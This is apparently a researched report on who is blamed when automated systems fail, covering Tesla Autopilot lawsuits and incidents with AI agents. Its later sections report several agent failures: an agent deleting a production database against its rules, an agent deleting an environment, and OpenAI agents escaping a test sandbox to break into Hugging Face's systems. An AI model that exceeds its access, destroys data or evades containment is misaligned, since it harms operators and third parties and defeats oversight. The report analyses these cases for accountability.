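Uber trained and paid its test drivers to supervise the car, but Tesla owners supervise theirs without such training. They learn what the car can do from Tesla's advertising, the names of its features, the manual and the messages on the car's screen. Tesla has sold two main driver-assistance packages, both Level 2 systems. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving does more of the driving. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to that package's name after regulators complained, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

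### What the public heard and what drivers read

The table compares public statements about Tesla's driver-assistance features with what the company told its drivers or, later, a court. Most of the entries come from *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described the public statements and the manual's warnings in June 2025, and Tesla made its arguments in an August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict.

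| Subject | What the public heard | What Tesla told drivers or the court |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's job | October 2016 video: the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" | 2019 manual: Autosteer is for use "with a fully attentive driver" |
| Road signs | Musk, about late 2015: the camera can read "pretty much any sign" | 2025 motion: Musk had cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs |
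| Obstacles | Musk, September 2016: the radar will detect anything dense and start braking | 2025 motion: no car in 2019 could brake automatically for objects off the road and outside its lane |
| Supervision | Musk, April 23, 2019: by 2020 at the latest, "having a human intervene will decrease safety" | On-screen message at each use of Autosteer: keep your hands on the wheel and be ready to take over |

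The statements about signs are compatible because a car can detect a stop sign and still drive past it, as the Model S did at Key Largo. Musk's April 2019 statement was a prediction, and in the same remarks he said he expected Tesla to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six months.

The video is harder to reconcile with the manual, because it presents the driver as having nothing to do, while the manual requires full attention. But the video, which was partly staged, showed a different model, so it did not directly describe the 2019 car.

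The statements about obstacles come closest to a real contradiction. Musk said in 2016 that the car would know it was about to hit something dense, whatever the object was. Tesla told the court that the 2019 car braked automatically only for objects in its lane. The parked car at Key Largo was outside the lane but straight ahead, because the road ended there. Tesla can still answer that Musk spoke more than two years before it sold this car and did not promise that a car would brake while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

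Tesla was describing the system as a tool before the case went to court. The manual and on-screen messages already did so when the driver bought his car in early 2019, so the company was using this description and its public one at the same time. The public description also mattered to investors. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Tesla's shares traded at 170 times expected earnings, which it attributed to confidence in autonomous driving.

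The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, concluded that the name "Autopilot" is misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control. It noted that other carmakers generally prefer words such as "assist". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Even a small minority of confused drivers can cause many crashes.

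### The crash at Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He had switched on Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph.

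He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes.

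McGee had misused Autopilot for months. The car monitored his attention by measuring the force of his hands on the wheel, and it sounded warnings when it detected too little. If he ignored them, it switched Autopilot off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". He could switch it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. He received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. On his last trip he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had records of all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

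His testimony about what he expected from the car helped both sides. He said he had known Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he believed it would help him avoid collisions and would stop for a parked car. There is no evidence that he saw the 2016 video or heard Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

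### How Musk's statements reached the jury

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla on four grounds. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim. Under Florida law, the injured people themselves must have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo, who were standing beside the road, had not relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot.

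The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to trial. Judge Bloom had concluded that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot's design defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for and because it did too little to make sure that drivers were paying attention. The manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. According to Tesla's motion, the plaintiffs also argued that the lack of automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane was a defect.

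Musk's statements were relevant to whether the car's design was defective. Florida has two tests for a defective product: whether it performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The first test concerns consumers in general, so it did not matter whether McGee had heard Musk speak. Judge Bloom excluded statements that were clearly "forward-looking or aspirational" but admitted those about Autopilot in general. Each public claim about the system could therefore raise the standard by which jurors judged the car.

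Tesla later argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had repeatedly broken this limit by quoting Musk's predictions about full autonomy, and had presented his words to the jury as a company-wide misinformation campaign. According to Tesla, Judge Bloom decided at the end of the evidence that the statements could not support punitive damages because McGee had never heard them. By then the lawyers had already quoted them to the jury, and nobody outside the jury knows how much they influenced the award.

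### From 33 percent to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Angulo's losses | $70 million |
| Losses from Benavides's death | $59 million |
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
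| Tesla's 33 percent share | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | $242.57 million |

The headline in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives $329 million, the sum before the reduction for McGee's share. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and that Tesla refused.

Blaming McGee saved Tesla about $86 million in compensatory damages, or $1.29 million for each percentage point of fault assigned to him. But blaming him had limits, because about four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct, which the jury did not reduce by McGee's share of the fault. Awad and colleagues found that people blame a machine less when a human has also failed. The jury's split of fault is consistent with that finding, though a single jury can't confirm it.

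### Tesla's case

Tesla mainly argues that McGee caused the crash, and that no other car "would have stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by doing what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do, and that in the last five seconds he was in a better position to avoid it than Tesla was.

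The plaintiffs' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have kept McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One expert, Mary Cummings, testified that McGee's confusion about Autopilot had led to the crash, but she conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. She also conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have had his phone in his hand in an ordinary car.

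Tesla also points to its warnings. McGee had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before first using it, and a message about keeping his hands on the wheel appeared each time he engaged it. About 66 seconds before impact, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The manual was also available on the touchscreen, though the two sides dispute whether he read it.

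Tesla argues that the design of the 2019 Model S met or exceeded industry standards, and that tests showed none of that year's most advanced cars could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups, warns that jurors who see now-common safety features may wrongly treat an older car as defective for lacking them.

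The Chamber's broader objection is that a company could reduce its legal risk by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even if the technology saves lives overall. The plaintiffs argued that this car needed location limits and a camera that watches the driver because it had Autopilot, and nobody argued that every car needs them. The missing features might also have created dangers. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind. Uber delayed its test cars' brakes because of this kind of false alarm.

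That last argument is strong against the braking theory but weak against the other two. Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would not make a car brake for phantom obstacles. Tesla had also already told owners which roads were suitable, but its software didn't enforce the limit. Tesla's claim about other cars is narrow, because Tesla states in its motion only that the experts never named a 2019 car with all of the missing features. Some cars may have had one or two of them.

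Tesla had been warned that drivers would behave as McGee did. After the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, an NTSB report recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla did not respond to the report. In December 2023 it recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls. Cummings thought the changes would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash. The plaintiffs could therefore accept nearly everything Tesla argued about McGee and still claim that Tesla, which had recorded 23 strikeouts, should have acted.

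### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending on July 9, 2026, when the Chamber of Commerce and others filed briefs supporting Tesla.

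The attorneys general of all three states also sided with Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026).

Much of the dispute is about how to apply that cap. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Judge Bloom tripled the full $129 million, for a limit of $387 million. Tesla argues for tripling only its own $42.57 million share, for a limit of $127.71 million. The Chamber objects that under the judge's method, a defendant 1 percent at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. If the appeals court accepts Tesla's reading, shifting fault onto drivers will also lower the limit on punitive damages, by $3.87 million for each percentage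 point in a case like this one.

| Possible result on appeal | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's own share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's own share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing |

The argument for eliminating the punitive damages relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about a 2018 Model 3. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in that case, reasoning that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met all industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, adds that strict product liability requires no proof of fault, but punitive damages require conduct close to manslaughter.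 It argues that a company that met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was not mainly responsible for the crash cannot have been that reckless.

Judge Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads but declined to, despite the NTSB's recommendation. She wrote that a jury could find Tesla had put product development and profit ahead of human life. Even if the Eleventh Circuit agrees with *Banner*, Tesla would have to pay its share of the compensatory damages unless it also wins on liability.

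### Mendoza and the settlements

Blaming the driver has worked for Tesla before. Marquette University Law School reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. Just before another trial, Tesla settled a case over the death of a driver named Huang, who hit a concrete barrier while playing a game on his phone.

*Mendoza v. Tesla* concerned the company's advertising more directly. According to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026), another report on the Phoenix portal (凤凰网), Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving a 2014 Model S on a California motorway at about 4 a.m. on February 18, 2023. The car was on Autopilot at about 70 mph when it hit a fire engine that had stopped across the lanes to deal with an earlier accident. Mendoza Martinez died, and his brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was seriously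 injured.

The family argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's claims, including that it might be better than a human driver, had misled consumers. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts. But he let the fraudulent misrepresentation claim continue, finding the name "Autopilot" misleading and holding that Musk's public statements could support the claim. The family still had to prove its case at trial, but Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before a jury could hear it.

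The Phoenix report attributes the settlement to Judge Chhabria's ruling. That is plausible, but Tesla settled 16 months after the ruling, and the Benavides verdict came in between. The verdict seems to have made Tesla more willing to settle in general. By February 2026, Electrek counted at least four other Autopilot settlements since the trial, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California. In June 2026, Tesla settled a case about a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving. Settling avoids another verdict and the release of more internal documents, so a settlement is not an admission that the car was at fault. Settling also keeps judges and juries from deciding whether Tesla's public descriptions misled anyone.

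Car buyers have had less success as a group. They sued over Tesla's self-driving advertising between October 2016 and August 2024, and a court allowed them to proceed as a class. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that there was no proof that all of them had seen the disputed statement on its website. Ehsan's *Tesla Just Won in Court* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ended their class status in October 2026. Tesla's argument resembles the one that defeated the misrepresentation claim in the Benavides case, that a statement can't have misled people who never saw it. Courts in California have also ruled on Tesla's product names in cases that weren't about a crash.

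### Drivers who blame the car

McGee at first blamed himself. He told the police that he was driving, looked down and ran the stop sign, though he also mentioned using "cruise control". He later testified that he believed Autopilot, the emergency brakes and the collision warning had all malfunctioned. By then Benavides's family had sued both him and Tesla, so he had a reason to blame the car. Both accounts could be true if he was careless and the car was also defective.

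On June 19, 2026, a 2025 Model 3 in Katy, Texas, sped along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, failed to turn where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The sheriff's office said the driver reported using "an automated driving assistance system" at the time, according to World Auto Forum's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. The Next Web reports that he told police he had passed out while using it.

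Tesla replied within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, writing that the driver "manually overrode self-driving by pressing the accelerator all the way". He gave the speed as 73 mph and said the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

Federal investigators' preliminary findings support Tesla on the main point. The NTSB wrote in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on July 15, that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed.

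The driver's statement that the system was on may be literally true but misleading, because he had taken over control of the speed. He had a lot at stake, since prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1 and Avila's family has sued both him and Tesla. The charge does not prove his guilt, and someone who had passed out might not know what his foot was doing. But according to The Next Web, investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These suggest that he found the software too cautious, although they do not show what he did on that street.

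The Next Web concludes that the finding clears Tesla's software, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Covering Katy, a local news site, notes that the agency's report sets out evidence and leaves the cause for a later report. NHTSA has opened a separate investigation.

### What vehicle logs can and cannot settle

A Tesla records its speed, pedal positions, active features and warnings, often to a fraction of a second. These records can show whether the driver pressed the accelerator when the driver claims the car sped up by itself, or whether the system was on when the company claims it was off. In both crashes, the logs resolved some questions but not others.

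| Question | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the driver engaged assistance? | Yes; it switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and recorded no reason | Yes, before overriding it |
| How far did the driver press the accelerator? | No more than 20 percent | 100 percent |
| Which functions still worked? | The two sides disagreed about speed control and emergency braking | The preliminary report does not list them |
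| Why did the driver press it? | The log can't show this; McGee admitted he was looking for his phone | Unknown; the driver told police he had passed out |

Autopilot can stay engaged when a driver overrides part of it. At Key Largo, it kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator and controlled the speed. "The car was driving itself" and "the driver was in control" were each partly true. A log can show which function a person had taken over, but that doesn't determine how to describe the whole car. For the four questions about control, a log can help to show who chose the speed and who could have braked, but not whether Tesla should have allowed Autopilot to run on that road.

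The strikeouts in the logs show that McGee kept failing to respond to warnings, but not whether he misunderstood Autopilot or just ignored its rules. Tesla used this record as evidence that he was a reckless driver, while the plaintiffs used it as evidence that the company knew about his conduct and did not stop him.

Investigators can check a log against other evidence. In Katy, they had security camera footage of the car going straight where it should have turned. After a fatal crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, the NTSB (2021) took a matching Tesla to the site and tested which parts of Autopilot would engage there. Such checks matter because the carmaker usually understands the data best and may also be a defendant.

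The plaintiffs in the Benavides case accused Tesla of keeping the Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Tesla's motion, Judge Bloom rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and found that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. But she let the jury hear how Tesla had handled the data. Cummings told reporters afterwards that she thought the punitive damages were partly a response to a cover-up. Tesla quoted her comment as proof that the evidence had inflamed the jury.

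Tesla published its reading of the Katy log four days after the crash, more than three weeks before the NTSB's report confirmed the main point. But in 2025 it withheld the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential. A company can give a one-sided picture with accurate data if it releases the data only when they suggest the driver was at fault.

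## Chatbots and software agents that fail at work

A Tesla's log can show whether the driver or the software was controlling the speed. Control is divided differently in chatbots and office agents. People give them instructions, such as a company's written rules or a customer's request, and permissions, such as the power to delete files. The AI model makes its own choices within those permissions, and it may ignore an instruction.

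A company explaining a failure can blame the AI by emphasising the model's choices, or blame user error by emphasising the instructions or access a person gave it, whichever suits the company. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, separates instructions from access and argues that access usually decides how much damage an agent can do. A written rule works only if the model follows it, whereas an agent can't use access it doesn't have. Suppose the shop in the refund example tells its agent never to pay the same customer twice, and the agent does so anyway. The agent broke its instructions, but the shop let it pay up to $200 without approval, so the broken rule doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

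### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the refund within a week, but did not get it.

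In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission".

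That famous phrase is Rivers's reading of the argument. The airline's position was broader and would also have covered a human employee who gave wrong advice by phone. An Air Canada employee argued the case, which was over a claim of $880 Canadian, so it is weak evidence that the airline had a strategy of blaming AI.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers held that the airline is responsible for everything on its site, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary web page, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88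 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The airline also blamed the customer, arguing that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct policy on the site. A year before the decision, an Air Canada representative had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The email shows that Air Canada could correct what its chatbot told people, which is hard to reconcile with treating the chatbot as responsible for its own words. The admission does not strictly conflict with the airline's later argument, because a company can admit an error and still deny that it owes money for it.

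Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unknown whether its instructions were wrong or the software made up the policy. Rivers did not need to know, because the chatbot had permission to answer customers on the airline's behalf. Naeem Siddiqi, a credit-risk expert quoted in Global Finance's *AI and Lenders*, says the ruling set a precedent, but Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Courts may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

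### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 it was using an AI coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. When it hit a login mismatch, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live customer database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

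The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. It is detailed enough to separate the three parts.

| Part | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rules told the agent not to guess, and not to run destructive git commands unless the user asked | Cursor and PocketOS |
| Permissions | The agent could read a file holding an access token; the token could delete any volume, with no confirmation step | PocketOS stored the token; Railway decided what tokens could do |
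| Model's choices | The agent searched for a token, assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system, and went ahead | The agent, using a model that Anthropic trained |

The statement "the agent broke its rules" is true of the rule against guessing. The agent also went against the purpose of the rule about git commands, but not its wording. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

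Brinsa writes that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given, but Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete anything. PocketOS therefore gave the agent that power without meaning to. If an employee went looking for a master key, found it in an unlocked drawer and used it, the employee and the employer would share the blame.

Crane described the agent as autonomous and its suppliers as responsible. He wrote that it had decided to delete the volume "entirely on its own initiative", but also that this was not a story about one bad agent. He blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for giving every token full powers and storing backups in the same volume as the data. He noted that Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before. His list of failures omitted PocketOS's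 own decisions to leave the token where the agent could read it and to keep no recent copy of the data elsewhere. He also said he had contacted lawyers. As both the deployer and the user, he gained most from an account in which the agent acted alone and the companies behind it had allowed this.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Days later he blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The word "customer" links the agent to PocketOS, and "rogue" suggests that it went beyond what Railway allowed, but Railway's system had carried out the request as designed. In the same statement, Cooper conceded that the agent had used an old route that lacked the usual delay on deletions, and said Railway had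 since fixed it. Railway recovered the data from offsite backups within half an hour of Cooper speaking to Crane.

Cursor's documentation from before the failure, which Crane quotes, describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from damaging live systems. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either.

Much of the press treated the agent as the main actor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, called the agent "culpable" and reported that it had apologised. Mallett also wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, while Leib called Cursor a Railway product. Both claims are wrong, and readers of either story would have struggled to work out which company had done what.

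The agent wrote its "confession" after Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had acted on its own. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to treat the chatbot's account of itself with caution. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. The request to Railway and the token's permissions are better evidence, because anyone with the records can check them.

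### Amazon blames the user

Amazon used the opposite defence, blaming user error rather than its AI agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro had decided to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. Amazon replied that it was a coincidence that AI was involved. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for approval by default, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption had affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of China. The newspaper reported a second outage involving an AI tool, which Amazon disputed.

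Amazon's explanation may well be right about permissions, but it doesn't contradict the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The comparison with other tools is weaker on that point, because an ordinary script deletes something only if a person wrote it to do so. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineer gave the agent a job and the agent picked the method, as in the medium version of Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story.

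Calling the failure user error did little to shift legal responsibility away from Amazon. The company had built and deployed the agent, set its permissions and employed the engineer, so affected customers would hold Amazon responsible whatever the cause. The description mainly protected Kiro, which Amazon sells to other companies. It also made an unnamed engineer the most obvious person to blame. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that weak company controls contributed to the failure as well as one person's mistake.

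Amazon had advertised Kiro quite differently. In early December 2025, the month of the interruption, it announced a new version called the Kiro autonomous agent and promoted its ability to work for hours or days with little human help. The two descriptions share a product name and period, but the stakes were different, and the function may have been too. The new version was a preview that takes on whole assignments, while the reports describe engineers using Kiro on a particular system. Both descriptions can also be true, since an agent can work alone for days with permissions that someone set badly. Amazon would have contradicted itself only if it had told buyers that Kiro was safe to leave unsupervised with the same access.

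### Grok and its many causes

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. xAI or Musk named a different cause for each of Grok's scandals.

| Date | What Grok did | The explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers | Someone had changed its instructions without authorisation |
| July 2025 | Posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler | xAI: a code update outside the language model had made Grok echo extremist posts; Musk: Grok was too compliant with users |
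| January 2026 | Produced sexualised images of real people | Musk: Grok makes images only when users ask, and users who make illegal ones will face consequences |

None of these explanations is that Grok acted by itself. The first two concern instructions. In July 2025 xAI published the instructions it blamed, which told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. A chatbot that follows such instructions is behaving much as its developer told it to, so the explanation puts the fault on xAI. But it also protects xAI's main product, because the company stressed that the underlying model was not the cause. xAI launched a new version of that model, Grok 4, within a day of the scandal.

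The January 2026 explanation describes Grok as a tool, which puts responsibility on users. They did write the requests, and someone who orders an illegal image deserves blame for it. But xAI decided what Grok would produce. When it restricted the editing of images of real people later that month, it showed that it could have done so earlier. In the path model of blame, the users acted intentionally, while xAI had the obligation and the capacity to prevent the result. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the images in January (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

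Some news outlets reported that Grok had apologised for the images, quoting text it generated because a user asked for an apology. As with the PocketOS confession, the software produced the words, and readers saw an apology that no one at the company had made.

The explanations differ because the failures differed, which is a good reason for a company to change its account. xAI's general claims about Grok were about how intelligent and truthful it was, and they do not conflict with the explanation that "users asked for it". Grok is therefore better evidence of a company choosing the most convenient true cause than of a company contradicting itself.

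### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, blaming "an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

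In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and willing to go to "extreme lengths". It also disclosed that the test prompted them to attack software and that it had run the test without its usual safeguards. The models are the subject of almost every verb in its account of the intrusion. OpenAI wrote in one sentence that it ran the test without the safeguards, and in another only that they "were intentionally not enabled".

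Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the claim that the models "went rogue" to the company, but OpenAI's statement does not contain the word "rogue". When reporters describe an AI as more autonomous than the company did, the company can benefit from the stronger description.

Experts disagreed over how much the models had done by themselves. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects that describing the models as rogue shifts some of the blame away from the company. He points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and argues that the system followed its prompt. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has similarly objected to describing AI tools as if they were people. Colin Shea-Blymyer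 of Georgetown University, however, says the AI carried out the attack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

Cools is right about the safeguards but only partly right about the prompt. OpenAI told the agents to attack software inside the test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) quotes agents that noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Some went ahead, while others called it unethical and refused to take part. If agents with similar tasks and access behaved differently, the instructions and permissions alone can't explain what happened, and the models' choices mattered.

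The same document shows how much those choices depended on OpenAI. In later reruns of the test, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Training had rewarded some earlier models' attempts to cheat by probing the systems around them, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the break-ins. OpenAI had also set tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. So "the model chose to" is accurate, but the developer had influenced the choice through training, task design and the decision to leave out safeguards.

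In the PocketOS case, the token worked as Railway had designed it, and nothing blocked the agent. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to cut its agents off from the internet, but they got around the barrier, so they broke a technical limit as well as a written one. This strengthens the case for describing the agents as autonomous, but leaves open whether OpenAI should have expected the barrier to fail.

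OpenAI addressed that question in August, when it called the incident a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred" and wrote that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Staff had seen an agent get unauthorised internet access in late May, and OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those missed signs. OpenAI admitted too much for this to be a good example of a company hiding behind its AI, although its phrase "for us and for the world" presents a failure at one company as a problem for everyone.

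### California's account of who acted

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair business practices. In the complaint, he criticizes "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and the company's "self-serving statements" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta alleges that the hacking was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In his office's announcement, he blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

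Other states had already focused on the company's role. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the model, although OpenAI says it was for internal research only. Here, too, the wording suited the speaker, since releasing a dangerous model sounds worse than failing to contain one.

Bonta does not deny that the agents acted on their own. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint about models that "fail to follow instructions", cheat and try to deceive the people monitoring them. The state needs this description to show that the tests endanger the public. A zoo that leaves a gate unlocked is responsible when a tiger gets out, even though nobody told the tiger to leave. The more dangerous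 the tiger, the stronger the case against the zoo. The state can therefore accuse the company using the same description of autonomy that the company can use as an excuse.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This claim has some support. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted their own systems had behaved similarly. But a problem the whole industry knew about was also easier to foresee. Pusateri spoke of "misaligned model activity" and did not argue that the models' independence excused the company. California's AB 316 gives OpenAI another reason to avoid that argument.

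California and OpenAI also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. OpenAI points to the detailed technical reports it has published and to an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so OpenAI has much more to fear from the orders and the profits claim.

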